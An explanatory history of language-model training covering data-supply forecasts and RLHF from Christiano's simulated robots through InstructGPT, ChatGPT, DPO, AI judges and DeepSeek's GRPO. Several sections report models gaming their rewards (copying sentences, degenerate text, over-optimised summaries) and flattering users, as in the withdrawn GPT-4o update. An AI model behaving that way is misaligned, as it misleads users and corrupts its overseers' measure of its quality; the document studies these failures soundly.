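The leading American laboratories seldom publish dataset sizes, so for their runs in 2026 the best available guide is compute. Villalobos and colleagues combine the rule of six operations per parameter per token with 20 tokens per parameter:

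training tokens = √(20 × compute ÷ 6)

A training run that kept up with the compute trend would use about 4.3 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. If all of that went into pre-training at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the run would need about 120 trillion tokens, over three times as many as Qwen3 was trained on. The figure would be lower if some of the compute went to reinforcement learning, as it does in current models, and higher if the run used more tokens per parameter.

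### Estimating the stock of human text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much public text exists by starting from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. The average page in Common Crawl has around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their simulation, which accounts for the uncertainty in each number, gives a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% range of 130 to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion. As a check, they estimated how much text internet users write each year and added up the years. The total, about 3,100 trillion tokens, is an upper limit because it includes private messages and closed platforms.

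Two adjustments turn the raw count into an amount useful for training. The first removes low-quality text. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models did best when developers discarded much of the deduplicated web text, and conclude that 10% to 40% of it is usable, or roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. The second multiplies that amount by 3 to 5, because a model can learn from the same text more than once.

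With both adjustments, the effective stock is about 400 trillion tokens by 2028. Epoch AI's June 2024 summary gave around 300 trillion, which also appears to be adjusted, since it is well below the raw 510 trillion. People who quote 300 trillion as the amount of human text on the internet therefore understate the raw amount and overstate the amount of distinct, good text. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens are 12% of 300 trillion, but they could be between a fifth and nearly three quarters of the distinct text worth using.

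In this model, the supply of text grows by at most about 10% a year, while the largest datasets more than double annually. Villalobos and colleagues expect a single training run to use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. That run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP. If developers trained on five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, they would use up the stock a year earlier, with about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. A hundred-day run on Colossus 2 could supply most of that compute.

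The date depends surprisingly little on the size of the stock. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a larger supply postpones the limit by:

delay in years = log(increase in supply) ÷ log(2.4)

Even if the stock of text were ten times larger than estimated, developers would use it up only 2.6 years later. For the same reason, finding one more large source of text would give them only limited extra time.

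### Using the same text again

AlexNet went through its images 90 times, but GPT-3 went through even Wikipedia only 3.4 times.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues measured how repeating training text affects a model's loss. They trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens, varying both the compute and the number of times the text repeated. With compute held fixed, up to four passes through the same text gave almost the same loss as using new text throughout. A developer with 100 billion tokens could therefore train a model about as well as a developer with 400 billion. By this measure, OpenAI lost very little by repeating Wikipedia.

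Each further repeat adds less. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula that converts repeated text into the amount of new text that would produce an equally good model. Villalobos and colleagues report that, by this formula, even unlimited repetition is worth at most 3 to 15 times the original text. They used 5 as the upper end in their own forecast because reaching the highest value would require a very wasteful number of passes over the text.

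The forecast that text will run out in 2028 already allows for repetition, which is sometimes offered as a reply to such forecasts. Without repetition, the limit would come sooner. Four passes over the same text are worth a fourfold increase in supply, which delays the limit by 19 months under the delay formula. The experiments on repetition stopped at 9 billion parameters, and larger models can memorise more, so frontier models may tolerate less repetition.

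### Private text, images and video

Social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens that search engines cannot reach, according to Villalobos and colleagues. Adding both to a high estimate of the public web would triple the raw stock and delay the limit by about a year and a half. No developer is likely to use all of it, because competing companies own the platforms, much of the writing is poor, and training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy.

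Paying people to write is possible but expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, about as much as Common Crawl contains, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

Villalobos and colleagues conclude that neither images nor video is plentiful enough to prevent a shortage of training data. The web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion text tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion. If each of these tokens were as useful for training a language model as a token of text, they would increase the raw supply about fourfold and delay the shortage by some 20 months. The researchers see more potential in scientific data, and cite a forecast that genetics alone would produce between 2 and 40 million terabytes a year by 2025. It is unknown whether training on gene sequences would help a model write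 or reason better, but in one experiment on several kinds of data, models trained on an even mixture of text and other data benefited somewhat from the combination.

### Text that models write

Synthetic data, which models generate, is the only source that can grow as fast as demand. In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year.

Text generated by a model is less varied than the text the model learned from, which is a weakness when it is used as training data. For example, if an expression appears in one document in a million, a model that has learned this frequency perfectly still has a 37% chance of never using it in a million documents. In that case, a second model trained only on those documents would never encounter the expression, and a third trained on the second's output would lose still more. In experiments cited by Villalobos and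 colleagues, text became more uniform and less realistic after each round of training. Other experiments reduced the problem by keeping human text in the training data or by making the generated text more diverse.

The decline is therefore a strong argument against replacing all human text with synthetic text, but a weaker one against adding synthetic text to it. Developers can also filter what a model writes. In mathematics, programming and games, a program can reject wrong answers, so the remaining data may be better than the model's average output. AlphaGeometry, a program that solves geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples, as AlphaZero had done in games. Villalobos and colleagues considered synthetic data one of the most promising ways around a shortage, but thought it unclear whether this success would extend to ordinary language, where no program can check whether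 an essay is good.

Developers can also try to train models that learn more from each token. Better methods have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while dataset sizes have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If most of that improvement came from needing less text, it could cancel the growth in demand for text, but nobody has measured how much of it did.

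## 2017–2022: Human feedback, from simulated robots to ChatGPT

AlphaGo Zero could learn from the results of its games because the rules of Go determine who has won. No comparable rules determine whether a summary is good or an answer is helpful, but most people can tell which of two summaries is better, even if they couldn't write down a rule for it. From 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained networks to predict such judgements and used the predictions as a reward, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They applied it first to simulated robots and video games, then to summaries, and by 2022 had used it to train a version of GPT-3 to follow users' instructions.

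### Training a simulated robot to do a backflip

To train a robot to scramble an egg, a programmer needs a reward formula based on the robot's sensors. A simple formula often rewards behaviour that doesn't produce scrambled eggs. Demonstrations can sometimes replace the formula, but people cannot easily demonstrate movements for a machine with many joints and an unfamiliar shape. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people only to recognise good behaviour.

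Nobody could judge everything a program does, because reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict what a person would prefer. Three processes ran at the same time:

- The program acted in its simulated world, and reinforcement learning made the actions that the reward model scored highly more probable.
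- A person watched pairs of video clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair.
- The reward model learned from all the choices collected so far.

The reward model gives every moment of a clip a score. If R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is:

p(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

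Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it easier to compare two clips consistently than to score each one consistently. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

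On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 comparisons per game, the programs improved on most of them and matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some. They did better than ordinary reinforcement learning in the racing game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, while a program trained on the game's score seldom discovers overtaking by chance. In Q*bert, the program never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

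People needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison, so each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers had no reward formula for a backflip, but they trained a simulated one-legged robot to do one and land upright using 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour.

The researchers also tested whether the timing of feedback mattered, using simulated judgements that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward. When these judgements came only from the start of training, the reward model's training data didn't cover the situations that the program reached later. In the table-tennis game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless identical rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the program learns.

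### Language models that learned to copy

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The model wrote four continuations of a passage from a novel, and a paid labeller picked the most cheerful one or, in a separate task, the most vividly descriptive. After about 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

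A reward model learns from ordinary text, so its scores for very unusual text are unreliable. A language model trained on those scores can drift towards strange text that happens to score highly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted from the score a penalty that grew as the model's probabilities moved away from their original values. In a test without the penalty, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" because a program that rated sentiment gave them high scores.

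The researchers also trained models to summarise news articles and posts from Reddit, using 60,000 choices. These models mostly copied whole sentences.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| How often the model copied whole sentences | 71% | 98% |
| Labellers preferred it to the human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| Labellers preferred it to the first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
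| Accurate summaries, out of 30 checked | 26 | 29 |
| Accurate summaries after supervised fine-tuning only, out of 30 | 8 | 19 |

Copying had an advantage because a sentence lifted from an article is usually still true. The supervised fine-tuned models paraphrased more, but they often swapped names or combined sentences wrongly. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy, but none to penalise copying.

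Labellers preferred copied sentences to nearly every human-written summary. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers checked mainly for copying, since this is a fast way to confirm that a summary is accurate. The researchers agreed with each other on the best of four options about 60% of the time, but with the labellers only 38% to 46% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. The model had learned what the labellers rewarded, which differed from what the researchers wanted.

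A programming error showed how closely such training follows its reward. The error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write whatever labellers would rate worst. It also reversed the penalty for drifting from the original model, so the text stayed fluent. Because the instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening text was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

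### Better summaries, and a reward model pushed too far

For their next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), OpenAI's researchers supervised the labelling more closely. They gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. They also collected judgements in large batches, which made quality easier to control. Labellers now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on which of two summaries was better, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

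The team collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train models of GPT-3's design. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those by the people who wrote the posts 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, with supervised fine-tuning only, 43% of the time. The models trained on feedback also wrote good summaries of news articles, although they had been trained only on Reddit posts.

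Part of the improvement came from the models learning to write longer summaries, which cover more of a post. When Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, the preference for a larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, fell by about five points to 65%. The experiment also does not show whether judgements are more useful than good demonstrations that take the same effort to collect. Collecting the judgements took thousands of hours, and the researchers could not put as much effort into new written demonstrations, so the supervised models learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had posted.

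Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimise summaries for a reward model's score. They trained a series of models against an early version of the reward model, each with a weaker penalty for departing from the starting model. Labellers preferred the summaries from lightly trained models to those from the starting model. With further training, the reward model's scores kept rising but labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the over-trained model wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with swearing and a plea for help.

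This failure is called over-optimisation. The reward model learned from a limited number of ordinary summaries, so it makes errors, and they are largest for text unlike those summaries. Reinforcement learning adjusts the summarising model to get higher scores from the reward model. Early in training, a high score usually means a good summary, but later it increasingly results from one of the reward model's errors.

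Simpler measures fail in the same way. ROUGE, a standard score, counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. Choosing summaries by their ROUGE score stopped improving them earlier than choosing them with a reward model did, and at a much lower level of quality.

### Instruction tuning on public datasets

An assistant has to handle many tasks besides summarising. In 2021 two groups, one at Google (FLAN, by Wei, Bosma and colleagues) and one led by the company Hugging Face (T0, by Sanh, Webson and colleagues), tried to teach models to follow instructions in general. They took many existing public datasets and put instructions in ordinary language in front of the examples. A labelled film review, for instance, became a request to decide whether the reviewer liked the film, followed by the correct answer. Each group then fine-tuned one model on the whole mixture and tested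 it on kinds of task that they had left out of the training.

Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks, each phrased with instructions. T5 had also put every task into the form of text, but it still needed training on each one. Several groups found that instruction tuning improves a model's performance on tasks it has not trained on, with or without examples in the prompt. The method costs little because it uses data that people have already labelled. But researchers built most of these datasets to be easy to score, so they contain many questions with one correct answer and few requests for a poem or a business plan.

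### InstructGPT: demonstrations

OpenAI combined supervised fine-tuning and human feedback in InstructGPT, a family of models based on GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors supplied the demonstrations and judgements. OpenAI chose them by testing how well they recognised sensitive content and how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own.

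The project needed realistic requests, but people seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which did not follow them well, so the contractors wrote the first prompts themselves. OpenAI trained an early model on their demonstrations and released it to customers in 2021. After notifying customers, it collected the prompts they typed into its test page. The researchers removed personal details and took at most 200 prompts from each customer. Almost half of the customers' prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement. More than 96% of the data was in English.

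For supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote the answer the model should give to each prompt. The dataset had about 13,000 training prompts, about 11,300 from contractors and 1,400 from customers. The researchers often built several prompts from one instruction by changing the accompanying examples, so the dataset was less varied than its size suggests. Training used the same kind of next-token prediction as before, but on these demonstrations instead of web pages.

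The model went through the data 16 times. Its loss on validation examples stopped improving after the first pass, which is normally a sign to stop training, but people preferred the answers of models that had trained for longer. A demonstration is only one of many good answers, so a model can get worse at predicting the contractor's exact words while its own answers improve.

### InstructGPT: from rankings to a reward model

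In the next step, the model wrote between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, from 6 for four answers to 36 for nine. Reading the prompt takes time, so ranking several answers together yields far more comparisons per hour than judging one pair at a time.

The reward model was a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. Its last layer outputs a single number, the score of an answer, instead of probabilities for the next token. Its loss for one prompt is:

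loss = −(1 ÷ number of pairs) × Σ ln σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. If the first answer scores 1 point more than the second, the model predicts that a contractor will prefer it with this probability:

σ(1) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1) = 1 ÷ 1.368 ≈ 73%

| Score of the preferred answer minus the other | Predicted preference | Loss |
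|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Training raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of the others, with larger changes where the prediction was wrong. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scale so that the contractors' demonstrations scored 0 on average.

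A first attempt treated each pair as a separate training example, so the same answer appeared in up to eight updates and the reward model overfitted within one epoch. Putting all pairs from a prompt into the same update prevented this overfitting and saved computation, since the network processed each answer only once.

Two contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons, so the finished reward model could hardly have matched their choices much better than it did. In an experiment, separate reward models, each trained on the choices of four fifths of the contractors, predicted those contractors' choices 72% of the time and the remaining fifth's 70% of the time.

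### InstructGPT: reinforcement learning

The last step needed no new human judgements. The model answered about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and training made high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that repeats these steps:

1. The model writes answers to a batch of 512 prompts, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
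2. The reward model scores the complete answers.
3. Another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. An answer that scores above the estimate is better than usual for that prompt.
4. An update raises the probability of the tokens in better-than-usual answers and lowers it in worse ones. A limit removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than about 20% in one round, which keeps training stable.

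The model wrote 256,000 answers in all, or about eight for each prompt. Training maximises this quantity:

objective = average of [score − β × ln(p_new ÷ p_start)] + γ × average of ln p_new(pre-training text)

Here p_new is the probability that the model being trained assigns to its answer, and p_start is the probability that the supervised fine-tuned model assigns to the same answer. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8.

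The term with β is the penalty for drifting. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and training has doubled the probability of every one of them:

penalty = 0.02 × 100 × ln 2 ≈ 1.4

Another answer whose probability has not changed incurs no penalty. To be worth as much after the penalty, the new answer must score 1.4 points higher, a gap at which the reward model predicts that people would prefer it 80% of the time. The model can still change a lot, but only where the expected gain is large.

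Ziegler and colleagues give the result that perfect training would reach:

final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score ÷ β)

With β at 0.02, scoring 1 point higher would multiply an answer's relative probability by e^50, so the model would nearly always write the highest-scoring answer. Real training runs may stop far short of that, as Ziegler and colleagues' run did after two million continuations. Both the penalty and the amount of training therefore limit over-optimisation.

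The term with γ continues training the model on its original task. Without it, reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, the everyday-situations test HellaSwag, and translation from French. OpenAI's researchers called this loss an "alignment tax" because it resulted from training the model to behave as users want.

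Mixing in text from GPT-3's training data, with eight passages for every answer the model wrote, reduced the drop in scores on every dataset. InstructGPT then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Contractors liked the answers about as much as before. Increasing β worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

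### What customers and contractors got

The main test used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, though both models have 175 billion parameters. When GPT-3 received a carefully chosen prompt with examples to help it follow instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3.

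When prompted in French to write a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more writing exercises, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Very little of the fine-tuning data was in French, so InstructGPT had apparently learned something general about following instructions, though it often replied in English to requests in other languages.

In tasks that supplied the source text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The evidence on general truthfulness is less clear. Ouyang and colleagues write in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. In their results section, they call the improvement small but significant, and they thank two outside researchers for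 pointing out that automatic scoring had exaggerated it.

When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT wrote passages that were much more toxic than GPT-3's. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT was no better than GPT-3, and asking it for respectful answers made its score slightly worse.

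OpenAI compared InstructGPT directly with instruction tuning by fine-tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, from T0. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. GPT-3 fine-tuned on the 13,000 demonstrations alone also did better than either model. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the public datasets' focus on classification and questions with checkable answers, which made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The test favoured InstructGPT, which had trained on prompts from the same service, but it does show that the public datasets were a poor substitute for the requests people really made.

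### A small share of the compute

Ouyang and colleagues published the compute for the main stages of the largest model:

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

The table leaves out the reward model, but the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives an upper limit on its training compute. Even if every prompt had nine answers and every text filled the 2,048-token context window, one epoch of training would have taken less than 0.3 petaflop/s-days.

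Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days probably went into the extra pre-training text. Eight passages for each of 256,000 answers make about 2 million passages. If each filled the context window, the total is:

6 × 175 billion × 2.05 million × 2,048 tokens ≈ 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP ≈ 51 petaflop/s-days

On this estimate, preventing the losses on benchmarks took several times as much compute as teaching the model to please the contractors.

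OpenAI's researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, fine-tuning with human feedback was a better investment than training a larger model, because it had improved answers more than making the model a hundred times larger had. That is fair as a statement about preferences, but the smallest InstructGPT was probably still less capable than the largest GPT-3. The GPT-3 version of the same size could hardly add three-digit numbers, and 13,000 demonstrations are unlikely to have taught it everything else the largest version could do. People preferred the small model because it attempted the task they gave it, while GPT-3 often continued the text in some other direction.

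### Whose preferences?

A reward model reproduces the judgements of particular people. Of the roughly 40 contractors, 19 answered a voluntary survey. About 22% of those respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35. OpenAI's researchers also shaped the result by writing the instructions and settling doubtful cases. The prompts came from customers OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list that began with its employees' contacts. Usually only one contractor judged each comparison, so the data did not show where people disagreed.

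Ouyang and colleagues accept nearly all of this. They write that they matched the model to a specific group for a specific use and did not claim that the group was the right one. As a partial answer, they hired other contractors who had produced no training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did. But the new contractors came from the same two agencies, so the test shows only that the model had not adapted to a few individuals. The researchers also suggest training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups, while acknowledging that no single model can satisfy everyone.

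The instructions also changed during the project. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first for the training data, but put truthfulness and avoiding harm first for the final evaluation, because OpenAI considered these more important. InstructGPT therefore usually did what users asked, even when the result could be harmful. OpenAI left refusals for later work, partly because a model that learns to refuse may also refuse harmless requests.

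### Flattery and other ways to a high score

A reward model learns what people approve of, and people often approve of answers that agree with them. InstructGPT already showed a mild form of this problem. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave an answer that listed several theories about the benefits, though the answer also included a statement that no scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few training prompts contained false assumptions, and thought that deliberately collecting difficult prompts would largely solve the problem.

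OpenAI's researchers also traced InstructGPT's excessive hedging to the contractors' instructions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model answered that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved. OpenAI had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the reward model had apparently learned to score hedged answers highly even when the answer was obvious.

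Better prompts have not been enough to remove flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because it praised and agreed with users far too much. OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it.

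An experiment published later that year helps explain why such tests can fail. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again. If people give higher ratings to answers that serve them badly, collecting more ratings of the same kind will train the reward model to favor those answers more reliably.

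A reward model's bias toward length is easier to measure. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. When an edit shortened the summary, the reward model preferred the edited version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. Training against such a reward model pushes answers to be longer than people want.

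OpenAI's researchers guarded against these errors with the penalty for drifting, a limited amount of training, and fresh judgements of the newest model's answers. The fresh judgements correct the reward model where it has begun to fail, as the experiments with Pong had suggested. All three measures help when the reward model misjudges what labellers would prefer, but not when people themselves prefer the worse answer, as labellers did with the copied summaries in Ziegler and colleagues' study and users did with the flattering GPT-4o.

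### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. According to the announcement, OpenAI used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in how it collected data. It started from a GPT-3.5 model, an improved successor to GPT-3 that had finished training early that year.

ChatGPT's training differed from InstructGPT's mainly in the form of the data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues. For the reward model, it took messages from trainers' conversations with the chatbot, generated several alternatives to each and asked trainers to rank them. It then repeated the reinforcement learning several times. OpenAI did not publish the number of conversations, the size of the model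 or the compute it used.

The announcement also listed weaknesses familiar from earlier experiments. ChatGPT was often too wordy, which OpenAI attributed to over-optimisation and to trainers who preferred long answers that looked thorough. It also sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded convincing. OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and that a more cautious model would decline questions it could answer. Demonstrations could also mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on the information the model has, and the trainer may have different information. Training a model to state facts it lacks can teach it to invent them.

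Developers had been able to use related models through OpenAI's paid service for months before ChatGPT, so its success owed little to a sudden increase in the scale of pre-training. ChatGPT let anyone type a question into a web page, get an answer and ask a follow-up question, without having to find a prompt that produced a useful answer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users within five days. In February 2023 Google and Microsoft both presented their own conversational assistants.

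ChatGPT's release also gave OpenAI a new source of human feedback. InstructGPT had relied on about 40 contractors and customers of OpenAI's service for developers. ChatGPT's users supplied far more prompts and could rate the answers, which gave OpenAI the kind of data it used in its 2025 GPT-4o update.

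## 2023–2026: Reinforcement learning takes a larger part in training

For InstructGPT, contractors ranked answers by hand, and the reinforcement learning that followed took 1.6% as much compute as pre-training. Developers have since learned to train on such rankings without a reward model, and now use other language models to make many of the judgements. They have also begun rewarding correct answers to problems where a program can check the answer. This last change raised the compute used for reinforcement learning so much that, by July 2025, xAI appears to have used about as much for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pre-training.

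### Learning from preferences without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) does without a separate reward model by rearranging the formula that Ziegler and colleagues gave for perfect training, in which an answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(score ÷ β). The probabilities then give the score:

score = β × ln(p_new ÷ p_start) + a constant that depends only on the prompt

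In a comparison, both answers belong to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Putting these scores into the loss of InstructGPT's reward model gives a loss for the language model itself:

loss = −ln σ(β × ln(p_new ÷ p_start) for the preferred answer − the same for the other answer)

At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer e^5 (about 150) times more probable and the rejected answer e^5 times less probable. The difference is then 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1, the predicted preference is 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31.

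Developers can minimise this loss as they would in supervised fine-tuning, without using a value function or generating new answers. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as simpler and more stable to train. In the original experiments, it matched or beat PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, with almost no adjustment of settings. *Direct Preference Optimization* leaves open how well such models handle unfamiliar prompts and whether they suffer from over-optimisation. The basic method also learns from a fixed set of answers, so it lacks the new judgements that Christiano and colleagues found necessary when a program's behaviour changes during training.

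### Feedback from AI judges

Anthropic showed in 2022 that a language model could make many of the comparisons using a written list of principles, and called the approach Constitutional AI. The model receives the principles, a prompt and two answers, and picks the answer that fits the principles better. Its choices then train a reward model, as people's choices did before.

DeepSeek describes such a judge in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek instructed the judge to write its own answer first, correct any mistakes in the two candidates, and compare them for helpfulness, relevance and concision. The judge then chose one of five grades, ranging from the first answer being "significantly better" to the second being "significantly better". DeepSeek collected four verdicts on each pair, putting the answers in random order because a judge may favour an answer for its position. It averaged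 the verdicts and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference, making sure that the preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall.

AI judges are cheaper than contractors, but the reward model still makes errors that training can exploit. When DeepSeek trained a model to maximize a helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while the model's results on programming problems got worse. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards for only the last 400 training updates of its final model.

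### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards avoids judges altogether. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For a programming task, it runs the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats these steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one question, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities. DeepSeek used 16 answers.
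2. The checking program gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average: advantage = (reward − average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards
4. An update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. As in PPO, a limit keeps each change small, and a penalty discourages drifting from an earlier version of the model.

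Suppose the question is 17 × 24 and the model makes four attempts. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43.

| Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 384 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update makes the first attempt more probable, including all the working that led to 408. A correct attempt has a larger effect when correct attempts are rare. If three of the four attempts had been right, each correct one would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one would have had −1.73.

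If all four attempts are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) got better results by leaving such questions out of the batch. They also permanently dropped any question once the model solved it at least 90% of the time.

GRPO uses the group's average in place of PPO's value function, which is usually about as large as the model. The main advantage is the saving in memory and computation, since PPO came close to GRPO in DeepSeek's test on mathematics after careful tuning.

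This scheme checks only the final answer, so faulty reasoning that happens to produce the right number also earns a reward. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not check them reliably.

### o1 and R1-Zero

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI tested it on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average (9% in the announcement's appendix), while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Its score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000.

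The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation spent on each answer. People strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the amount of compute.

DeepSeek released its R1 models and a report on them in January 2025, and later revised the report. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and trained one version, R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek suspected that training on human solutions would limit what the model could discover, partly because such solutions often omit the checking and correcting that led to them. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for keeping its working separate from the answer.

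R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 training updates. Taking a majority vote among 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's answers grew longer, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "wait" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek describes a sudden increase in the use of "wait" as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to reconsider its work.

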